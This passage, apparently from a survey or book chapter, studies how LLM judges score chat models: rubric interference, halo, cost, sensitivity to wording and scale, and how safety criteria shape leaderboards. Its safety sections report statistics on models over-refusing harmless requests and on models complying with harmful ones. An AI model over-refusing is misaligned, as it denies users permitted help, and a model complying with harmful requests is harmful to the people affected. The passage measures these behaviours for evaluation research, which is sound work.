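The judges were three sizes of Qwen3 and a small Llama model. On HealthBench, where each answer has its own checklist, the researchers used at most ten items per answer. Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, scored each answer's items both together and separately, and its verdicts matched on every item for only 36% of answers. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance variation can't explain the mismatches.

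The 36% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because one changed item prevents an answer from matching fully. On single items, Qwen3-32B's joint and isolated verdicts agreed 88.7% of the time. If ten items each agreed independently at that rate, all ten would agree for 30% of answers (0.887¹⁰). For the same reason, the share of answers that matched fully fell from 80% with two items to 35% with eight, while agreement on single items barely changed (89.5% and 88.4%).

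Interference was worse when the judge scored on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with five-level scores, Qwen3-32B's agreement on single criteria fell from 83.7% with two criteria to 76.0% with eight. The average gap between joint and isolated scores grew from 0.20 to 0.36 points. Adding irrelevant criteria changed 27% of the judge's ResearchQA scores, but only 11% of its HealthBench verdicts.

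A likely cause is that the judge writes its analyses one after another, so the earlier ones can influence the later ones. The researchers examined Qwen3-14B's attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. While the model analysed the second criterion, about 17% of the attention they measured went to its analysis of the first. They then trained the judges to reason in joint scoring as they did in isolated scoring. After training, that share fell to 5% for Qwen3-14B, and agreement between the two methods on ResearchQA rose from 77% to 91% for Qwen3-8B. The training did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, and evaluators can't use it on commercial judges whose weights they can't access.

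Joint scoring can change a judge's verdicts without making them worse. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as a reference judge on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B agreed with it slightly more often in isolated scoring (83.0%, against 81.5% in joint), but Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often in joint scoring (77.3%, against 72.9% in isolated). Related criteria may sometimes point a judge to something relevant, and the four tests count this help as interference.

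### Why verdicts can change while the ranking holds

Scoring criteria together instead of separately can change the individual scores without changing their total. In one example, the user wanted the term for managing ethical issues through company policies, and a chat model answered "business ethics management". When Qwen3-14B scored the criteria separately, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it scored them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4, so the total was 10 both times.

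Totals can change and still keep roughly the same order. Qwen3-32B's joint and isolated totals on ResearchQA were identical for only 31% of answers and differed by 2.3 points on average, yet their correlation across individual answers was 0.91. Scattered changes have even less effect on a leaderboard, because it compares averages over many answers.

Switching from isolated to joint scoring changes the order of two models only if it raises the lower model's score, relative to the other's, by more than the gap between them. Suppose model A scores 3.9 in isolated scoring and model B scores 3.7. If joint scoring adds 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B, A still leads by 4.4 to 4.3. If it adds 0.5 to A and 0.8 to B, B leads by 4.5 to 4.4. This could happen if B writes very thorough answers, and naming completeness in the prompt makes the judge penalise their length less when it scores conciseness. Evaluators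 should worry mainly about interference that depends on a model's style, as it does here.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

Human scores on different criteria also correlate, so they are a natural baseline for LLM judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges, including several versions of Claude, score 977 Brazilian student essays on a national exam's five criteria, with all five scored in one call. The average correlation between criteria was 0.64 for the human scores, and the judges' correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Most of this correlation probably arises because good writers tend to do well on every criterion.

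Sunkavalli predicted every score from estimates of each essay's general quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then calculated the correlations between criteria in the parts of the scores that the predictions missed. The average correlation was 0.26 for the LLM judges and 0.15 for trained human raters on a set of English essays. The difference just exceeded the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set before collecting the data, so by that test the LLM judges showed more halo than the human raters.

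But the people and the judges had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. In a follow-up, 11 of the judges scored the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

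The reversal doesn't show that judges have less halo. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores separately. The combined analysis used scores from 11 judges and two people to estimate each essay's quality, so a human rater's opinion could count as halo if the judges didn't share it. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that judges have more halo than trained people and considers the question unresolved.

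In the audit, scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced halo but did not eliminate it, which fits the results of Hu and colleagues. When six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Brazilian essays this way, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was exploratory, and it covered student essays rather than chat answers.

### When isolated scoring is worth its cost

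In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods directly on three newer judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper, faster ranges. The judges gave about 5,000 verdicts on single criteria, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in one call. The answers and essays came from seven benchmarks with human labels, divided into nine sets. The researchers compared the methods' accuracy for each judge on each set, making 27 comparisons.

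The two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points in 16 of the 27 comparisons. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and only four showed a clear difference. Scoring the whole rubric at once raised the accuracy of both Luna and Gemini by about 6 points on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2.

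The gains on ELLIPSE may come mostly from more lenient scoring rather than from keeping criteria apart. The judges marked these essays far more harshly than the human raters did. Luna and Gemini became slightly more lenient when shown the whole rubric, which brought their scores closer to the human ones. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

Switching between scoring the criteria together and scoring them separately changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 23% of DeepSeek's and 12% of Gemini's. When the researchers repeated identical calls with the whole rubric for a tenth of the answers, 14%, 12% and 7% of the verdicts changed, respectively. More than half of the apparent effect could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. An evaluator who compares the two methods without repeating either will overestimate how much the criteria affect each other's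 scores.

Isolated scoring took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the bill was for text the judges generated, including their reasoning, and putting the whole rubric in one call reduced this part of the bill by only about a third. For Luna and DeepSeek, providers also charged less for instructions repeated from call to call. The extra cost grows with the number of criteria. For Gemini, isolated scoring ranged from 1.3 times the cost on a set with two criteria per answer to 2.5 times on one with ten.

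Isolated scoring is rarely worth using when an evaluator wants only an overall ranking of models that are far apart. The order of models on Arena-Hard was largely the same with both methods, and neither method was consistently closer to human labels.

The case for scoring each criterion separately is much stronger when the individual scores matter. A leaderboard that publishes a column for each criterion, or lets readers choose their own weights, depends on differences that halo and interference can blur. Individual scores also matter when a criterion is a pass-or-fail test, because one changed verdict can decide the result. Paying up to twice as much is reasonable in these cases, particularly for scores on a scale, where interference was worst.

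When two models are close, the evaluator can run a pilot to decide whether to score the criteria together or in separate calls. The evaluator should score a sample of each model's answers both ways and repeat one of the methods to measure the noise. If the gap between the models on a criterion changes more between methods than between repeats, the choice of method is affecting their order, and the evaluator should score that criterion separately for every model. The evaluator can also plant a few faults that affect only one criterion in the answers, to test whether the judge can tell the criteria apart even in separate calls.

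## What happens when safety is one of the criteria

A safety criterion is an instruction to the judge to mark down answers that could help someone do harm. It can change the order of two models only if some prompts could lead to harmful answers and the models respond to them differently. Almost any answer to a question about sorting a spreadsheet is safe, so the criterion has no effect there. Harmful requests also make little difference to the ranking if both models refuse them all in much the same way.

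Feuer and colleagues found nearly identical safety scores for most models on Arena-Hard-Auto. The benchmark has few risky requests, which may explain the similarity, but most of those models were also closely related, so they may have behaved alike.

### How many harmful prompts it takes

Suppose a careful model wins 48% of its comparisons with a compliant model on ordinary prompts. On harmful prompts, the careful model refuses and the compliant one does what the user asks. Without a safety criterion, the judge prefers the compliant model on 90% of the harmful prompts. Adding the criterion lowers that to 10%.

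If a share h of the test prompts are harmful, the careful model's overall win rate is

0.48(1 − h) + 0.10h without the safety criterion, and

0.48(1 − h) + 0.90h with it.

Without the safety criterion, the careful model's win rate is below 50% for any h, so the compliant model always ranks first. With it, the careful model's win rate is above 50% when h is more than 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. On a benchmark with 500 prompts, 24 harmful ones are enough to put the careful model first. If a tenth of the prompts are harmful, adding the criterion raises the careful model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.2%.

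The threshold depends on how close the models are on ordinary prompts and how firmly the judge applies the safety criterion. If the careful model won only 40% of ordinary prompts, harmful prompts would have to exceed 20% of the test. If the criterion raised the careful model's win rate on harmful prompts to 60% instead of 90%, the threshold in the original example would be about 17%. The choice of prompts therefore influences the weight of safety as much as the rubric does.

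### How users react to refusals

The example assumes that a judge without a safety criterion strongly prefers compliance, as human voters do. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena. He separated ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request seems harmful or improper, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the information or ability to help. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers and technical refusals 3.2%.

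Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% of comparisons, while responses that voiced an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27%.

The voter is the person who made the request, so these votes don't show that the refusals were wrong. Someone who wants a convincing phishing email will probably vote for the model that writes it, and the people who receive the email don't vote. But many of the refusals may have been unnecessary. About 70% were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals rarely won even on flagged prompts, where they won 11% of comparisons, compared with 7% on unflagged ones.

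Longer refusals did better, and refusals that engaged with the subject of the request also did better, but by less. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the form of refusals in an experiment with 480 people. They gave each participant a harmless or malicious motive for a neutral-sounding request. For example, a participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book or jokes to turn against a particular group.

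Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. The best alternative was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but nothing specific enough to act on. It provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. But GPT-4o as a judge and five reward models of the kind developers use in training often ranked partial compliance below every other form of refusal. Several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious. The participants were playing roles, so people with real malicious motives might react differently.

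A ranking based only on satisfaction could favour models that make things up. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which users were less satisfied with refusals than with answers containing invented information. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, but users who received these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than users who received none.

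*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures refusal aversion, the tendency of users to leave after a refusal. It uses public chat logs in which the same model refused some requests and answered others that were nearly identical, and compares how often users sent another message after each. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

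The drop in how often users continued after a refusal depended partly on who was using the model. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. Users who continued weren't necessarily satisfied. In the riskier sample, 78% of the non-empty messages after refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated or escalated the refused request. The models in these logs are now old, and the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

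Users' reactions to refusals can affect competition between developers. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) modelled users' choices from LMArena votes and found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky requests. A leaderboard that ignores safety would give those open models the same advantage.

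### Judges are more lenient than users

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) gave the same Chatbot Arena comparisons to two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. It used the MT-Bench prompt format, whose general version doesn't mention safety. If the judges favoured ethical refusals more than users did, that preference therefore probably came from the models rather than the prompt. The table shows how often each kind of answer won.

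| Answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, but this exaggerates the difference because the judges declared far fewer ties than users did. If a tie counts as half a win, as it does on most leaderboards, ordinary answers score about 51% with users, GPT-4o and Llama. Ethical refusals score about 28% with users, 40% with GPT-4o and 34% with Llama, so GPT-4o is about 12 points more lenient towards them than users are, and Llama is about 6 points more lenient.

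Pasch also estimated the penalty for a refusal after adjusting for the length of the answer, its similarity to the request, and the same features of the competing answer. An ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal reduced it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. The judges were therefore more lenient than users only towards refusals that cited ethical reasons.

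Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests it comes from the judges' safety training, though his data can't establish the cause. It may also matter that users are assessing refusals of their own requests and judges are not. He doesn't say whether users or judges are right. The judge's verdict is probably the better guide when a refusal prevents serious harm, and the user's vote is probably better when the request was harmless.

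The bias has little effect on a leaderboard with few sensitive prompts. If 2.7% of a model's answers are ethical refusals, a difference of 12 points on those answers changes its overall score by about 0.3 points. If 10% are, the change is 1.2 points, which could reorder models with close scores. Adding a safety criterion may also have less effect than the comparison of the careful and compliant models implies, because some judges already give refusals credit. Both of Pasch's judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less lenient.

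### Separate results for helpfulness and safety

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta evaluated safety and helpfulness separately. They had GPT-4 compare Llama 2-Chat's answers with ChatGPT's on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. The latest version of Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If they had pooled the prompts, safety would have accounted for 73% of the result only because it had more prompts.

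Touvron and colleagues wanted a more neutral judge than their own reward models, which might have favoured Llama 2-Chat. They also had people rate the models' safety on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke unsafe answers. They warn that the content standards for those ratings probably favoured their own models.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a training method that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals. The researchers collected human preferences for each goal separately and trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The table shows how many Elo points the final model gained over the original.

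| Evaluator | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |
| People | +364 | +238 |

Both GPT-4 and people rated the model as more helpful and less harmful than before, so making it safer did not make it less helpful. Its share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%. But the gain in GPT-4's ratings was slightly larger for harmlessness than for helpfulness, while the gain in people's ratings was much larger for helpfulness. Averaging the two gains gives about 257 points for GPT-4 and 301 for people, which hides this difference.

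Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% agreement) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). This supports asking people a separate question about each quality, though LLM judges may not benefit in the same way.

The researchers then combined the goals with fixed weights, subtracting ν times a harm score from the helpfulness score for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. High and low values improved one quality but worsened the other. Moderate values of 1 and 2 worked better, but still not as well as adjusting the weight during training. Safe RLHF gives harm a larger weight when it exceeds a set limit and a smaller one when it doesn't, so the limit works more like a pass mark than a fixed trade-off between the two qualities.

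Later work on the same problem still reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses GPT-4 to compare versions of a small Qwen model. After Safe RLHF training, the model beat its earlier version in 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness, but only 54% overall. The overall figure can be lower than both of the others because it came from different prompts and 35% of its comparisons were ties. An overall win rate is therefore not always an average of the rates for its criteria.

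Some newer rubrics also distinguish a refusal from a safe answer. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), six judges answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether a response was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, included explanations, and included warnings. A sixth question asked whether the response took account of cultural cues in the request. Scoring these separately lets an evaluator tell a safe, helpful answer from a safe but unhelpful refusal.

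### Why over-refusal has to count

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. If a rubric treats every refusal as safe, a model can improve its safety score by over-refusing.

Whether a rubric counts over-refusal as a failure can decide which of two models ranks first. Suppose 80% of a test's prompts are ordinary, 10% are harmful, and 10% are harmless but sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Model A refuses both the harmful and the alarming-sounding prompts, while Model B refuses only the harmful ones. Model A wins 52% of the comparisons on ordinary prompts and half of those on harmful prompts. If the judge prefers Model A's refusals of the alarming-sounding prompts 60% of the time, Model A wins 52.6% of all comparisons and ranks first. If the rubric counts over-refusal as a failure and the judge prefers those refusals only 10% of the time, Model A's win rate falls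 to 47.6% and Model B ranks first.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers unsafely. The table gives results for five models on OR-Bench, a test with many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

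| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.96 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 9.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 11.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 29.97 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 52.40 |

Falcon-3-7B ranks first if only harmful compliance counts, DeepSeek-R1-7B if only over-refusal counts, and Qwen-2.5-7B if both count equally. Airavata-7B would rank as the safest of the five by number of refusals, but it gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of harmful prompts.

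Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. With so few models, this doesn't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but it shows that one rate is a poor substitute for the other. A single model may still face a trade-off, just as a stricter spam filter catches more spam but also blocks more real email. But models differ in how well they recognise harm as well as in how strict they are, so one that recognises harm better can make fewer errors of both kinds.

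Sensitive words seem to trigger many over-refusals. Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for debating controversial subjects and refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. A judge that rewarded the second refusal as safe would be rewarding the model for not engaging with a harmless statement about identity.

The audit covers small and mid-sized models, several of them from 2023 and 2024, but refusals are also an unreliable guide to the safety of newer models. In a test with Chinese questions in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, and refusal rates alone didn't explain the difference.

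Over-refusal may be easier to measure than harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, which gave very similar over-refusal rates but often different verdicts on harmful compliance. A refusal is usually easy to recognize, but how harmful an answer is can depend on what the user already knows and intends to do.

### Three ways to include safety

An evaluator can make safety part of the overall verdict, set a minimum safety score, or report safety separately. The table compares the careful and compliant models under each design, on a test where 10% of prompts are harmful. The careful model is assumed to give harmful answers to 2% of those prompts, and the compliant model to 80%.

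| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| No safety criterion | The compliant model ranks first, with 55.8% of comparisons |
| Safety in the overall verdict | The careful model ranks first, with 52.2% |
| Pass mark of at most 5% harmful answers | Only the careful model qualifies for the ranking |
| Separate column for safety | The compliant model leads on ordinary prompts with 52%, and the careful model leads on harmful ones with 90% |

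Including safety in the overall verdict requires the fewest changes. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) prompts GPT-4 to rate "the harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail" of two answers, prioritise harmlessness, and give each answer one score. The judge can then consider the circumstances of each request. But the prompt doesn't specify how much priority to give harmlessness, and readers can't tell from the score how much the judge gave it.

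This design also lets a model make up for harmful answers by doing well on ordinary prompts. The compliant model would return to first place if its win rate on ordinary prompts rose from 52% to 54.5%, even if it complied with harmful requests just as often.

A pass mark prevents this, because a model that exceeds the limit can't qualify by writing better emails. The evaluator then ranks the remaining models on other qualities. Over-refusal also needs a limit, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. With limits of 1% for harmful compliance and 10% for over-refusal, only Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon-3-7B from the audit would qualify. Llama-3-8B would exceed the over-refusal limit by about one percentage point, so the result can depend heavily on where the evaluator sets that limit.

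Testing a strict limit also requires many prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 37% chance of giving none on 100 prompts. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 harmful prompts with no failures. The result holds only for the kinds of request tested, and only if the judge recognises every harmful answer.

A leaderboard can report safety in a separate column, as HELM Instruct did with harmlessness, so that readers can decide how much weight to give it. The safety score needs its own set of harmful prompts, because models mostly tie on safety in ordinary conversations. The leaderboard should also report over-refusal separately, so that a model that refuses harmless requests doesn't get the same score as one that refuses only harmful ones.

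Safety rankings are usually more reliable at the top and bottom than in the middle. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models with 12 versions of a judge prompt. MiniMax was consistently the safest and DeepSeek the least safe, but the order of the four models between them often changed. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern among 13 models when both the benchmark and the scoring method varied. Gemma-2-IT always ranked among the three safest, while one model fine-tuned for finance had ranks spanning nine positions. A pass mark is therefore more dependable if it falls in a wide gap between models' scores than if it separates models with similar scores.

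### Should a general ranking include safety?

The argument for including safety has four premises:

1. People use general rankings to choose models, and developers use them to decide how to train models.
2. A model that gives serious help to someone planning harm is a worse choice, even if that person is satisfied with the answer.
3. A ranking that doesn't address safety explicitly either rewards such help or depends on the judge's unstated views.
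4. Judges can assess safety well enough to make the ranking better than it would be without a safety criterion.

If all four premises are true, a general ranking should take safety into account. Pasch's two studies support the third premise well. Users rarely preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer, while LLM judges gave ethical refusals extra credit that their instructions didn't mention, so leaving safety out of the prompt doesn't make a ranking neutral.

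One objection to the second premise is that the most useful model is sometimes the best choice even if it is permissive. A company may filter harmful requests itself, or use the model only to summarise its own documents. This is a good reason to publish a ranking for helpfulness alone. But most readers of a general ranking don't have such filters, and the people a harmful answer could hurt don't choose the model.

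A harder question is whose standard of safety the judge should apply. A bank that trains staff to recognise fraud may need realistic phishing emails, while a school may want its model to refuse to write them. The judge may not apply a standard even when the rubric states it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their evaluations when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. Weng and colleagues found that four small judges changed many of their verdicts under a more lenient policy, so some judges can follow a new standard in some settings. An evaluator needs to test whether the chosen judge follows the chosen policy.

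Disagreement about standards matters less for the most serious harms, such as help with a violent attack, than for contested cases. In the experiment with 12 judge prompts, the measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 39.6 percentage points for requests involving copyright. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. A pass mark that covered only serious harms would avoid many of these disputes.

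A safety criterion can count the same quality twice. The harmlessness rubric in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives a simple refusal a 0 unless it offers a meaningful next step or tries to reduce the harm. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to someone who wants to build a bomb therefore scores poorly on harmlessness, although its answer harms no one. It is likely to lose marks for the same brevity under helpfulness. Adding a safety criterion can also reward refusals twice, if the judge already favours them without it.

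Clearer definitions would prevent much of this. Harmlessness should cover only the harm an answer could do, and helpfulness should cover whether it meets any legitimate need behind the request. A bare refusal to help with a bomb would then be harmless but not very helpful, and a refusal that directed a distressed user to support would do better on helpfulness. The evaluator should also check how the judge treats refusals before adding the criterion, because the judge's existing preference affects how much the criterion changes the results.

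The objection about hidden trade-offs applies mainly when safety is part of the overall verdict. A model with a 50% win rate may be excellent on ordinary requests and dangerous on harmful ones. Another with the same win rate may be safe but so cautious that it frustrates many users. Their developers would see the same score even though the models need different improvements.

The argument therefore supports assessing safety, but separately from the overall verdict. A better general ranking would exclude models that often help with serious harm, rank the rest on ordinary requests, and publish their rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal alongside. The exclusion would protect people who have no say in the ranking, and the two rates would let a bank and a school choose different models from the same leaderboard.

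## Changes in wording, order and scale that should not matter

After choosing the criteria, an evaluator must still decide whether to ask if an answer is "correct" or "accurate", whether to list relevance before or after clarity, and whether to use a scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Two evaluators who want to measure the same thing may make these choices differently, but their leaderboards should still agree. Experiments from 2026 show that such choices change many individual verdicts, but few of them check whether the order of the models also changes.

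### When a shift reorders the models

Rewording a judge prompt can change the ranking only if it shifts some models' scores more than others'. This can happen even when the judge gives equally good answers the same score. Suppose model A scores 6 on each of two requests and model B scores 9 and 2, so A leads with an average of 6 to B's 5.5. A new wording then makes the judge more lenient with very bad answers, raising every score below 4 to 4 and leaving the rest unchanged. The four answers keep their order, but B's average rises to 6.5, which puts it ahead of A. Wording that affects only one end of the scale changes the ranking most when some models are much more consistent than others.

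### Rewording the question

*JudgeSense*, first released in April 2026 and since rebuilt, measures how often a judge's verdict changes when the question is reworded. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate". Its 880 items come from datasets with human labels, and each of 25 judges answered under two wordings. The judges also answered identical prompts twice, to measure ordinary variation between runs. The table shows how much agreement fell beyond that variation when the wording changed, averaged over the judges that were consistent enough to measure.

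| Task | Judge's options | Extra loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two chat answers | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the large loss on summaries comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to rate the same summary inconsistently. When the researchers counted only whether a rating was at least 4, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings moved by one step on the scale. The losses for preference and relevance were small, and the researchers could not establish that they exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a difference that matters in practice, after allowing for similarities between judges from the same company.

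Stability varied widely between judges. On summaries, Llama-3-8B lost 33 points of agreement and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6. Larger models were not always more stable, since the largest of three Qwen3 models was no more stable overall than the middle one. None of the 25 judges came from OpenAI, whose models many leaderboards have used as judges.

The benchmark measures single verdicts and does not rank chat models, but its result for pairs of chat answers gives a sense of how much rewording could change a leaderboard. If rewording flipped an extra 4.5% of verdicts between two equal models, random flips would leave them level, while flips that all went against one model would lower its win rate from 50% to 45.5%, a drop of about 31 Elo points. The true effect on a ranking lies between these extremes, and agreement rates alone aren't enough to determine where.

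Rewording a question can also easily change its meaning by accident. The researchers withdrew the first version of the benchmark partly because one wording of the factuality question reversed what the answer meant, which made every judge look less stable. The rebuilt version has automatic checks for such reversals, but no person or independent model has confirmed that both wordings in each of the 40 pairs require the same judgment.

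### The order of options and criteria

A pointwise rubric often lists what each score means, from 1 at the top to 5 at the bottom. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (February 2026) tests whether a score's position in this list affects how often judges choose it. Six open-weight judges scored each answer with the list in ten different orders, which put each score in each position twice. A judge unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time.

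On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. Position had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B's choices. With the usual list from 1 to 5, Gemma's bias would raise scores and GPT-OSS-20B's would lower them, but either bias could affect all chat models about equally.

When the judges scored several criteria in one call, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. Most changes were modest, but the largest, for Qwen3.5-9B, was 0.80 on a five-point scale. These shifts are in addition to the rubric interference that occurs when the criteria themselves change.

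The researchers then ranked four answers to each request twice, once by their scores under the standard order of score descriptions and once by their average scores over all ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and dataset. The ranking of models over a whole benchmark may change less, because changes in opposite directions on individual requests can cancel. Some of the changes may also be broken ties. A judge that uses whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two of four answers the same score, while averages over ten orders include fractions that separate them.

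### The direction and length of the scale

In November 2026, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested the effect of reversing the scoring scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. Seven judges scored the same texts from five benchmarks on the normal scale, on the reversed scale, and on the normal scale again. The researchers converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale. In 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale changed more scores than rerunning the normal scale did.

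This study also measured the ranking of the systems being judged. The table gives results for five of the judges. The agreement figures and the first ranking column come from SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. The last column comes from BiGGen-Bench, where the judges scored answers from four language models. Both ranking columns give Kendall's tau between the normal and reversed rankings.

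| Judge | Same score on a rerun | Same score after reversal | Rankings, SummEval | Rankings, BiGGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 71% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Reversing the scale changed far more of Gemma's scores than a rerun did but barely changed its rankings, as would happen if most scores shifted by about the same amount. On SummEval, few of GPT-5.4's scores depended on the direction of the scale, but its rankings from the normal and reversed scales agreed less well than Gemma's. Its rankings from two runs on the normal scale differed by about as much, so the reversal probably wasn't responsible.

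On BiGGen-Bench, reversal changed the top model for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o mini, and it changed their rankings more than rerunning did. The other five judges kept the same order. With four models there are six pairs, so swapping two adjacent models lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. For GPT-OSS-120B, that swap was between the top two.

Most judges were least affected when they checked whether a summary agreed with its source, and more affected when they rated its coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that a source gives the judge a reference point outside the scale. Their results don't fit this explanation neatly, because safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

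The range of the scale can matter as much as its direction. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one of their two tasks, the judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Each judge used scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, with prompts at three levels of detail. The researchers converted every rating to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 or 15 people.

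The judges' average ratings typically differed from the human ones by only 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, about 15% of the range. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of this movement. Judges using it rated sentences as 0.31 points more toxic than people did, on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Among the other scales, changing the range moved toxicity ratings by an average of only 0.07 points.

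The experiment doesn't show whether the shift would reorder chat models, since the judges rated separate sentences that all came from one model.

No single scale length is best either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were slightly more accurate on the finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. In the experiment on the order of score descriptions, five of six judges showed the least position bias with three or five options, and more with two or nine. These results are compatible because a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't require a description for every score, but an evaluator who does describe every score has reason to keep the list short.

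### Longer and stricter instructions

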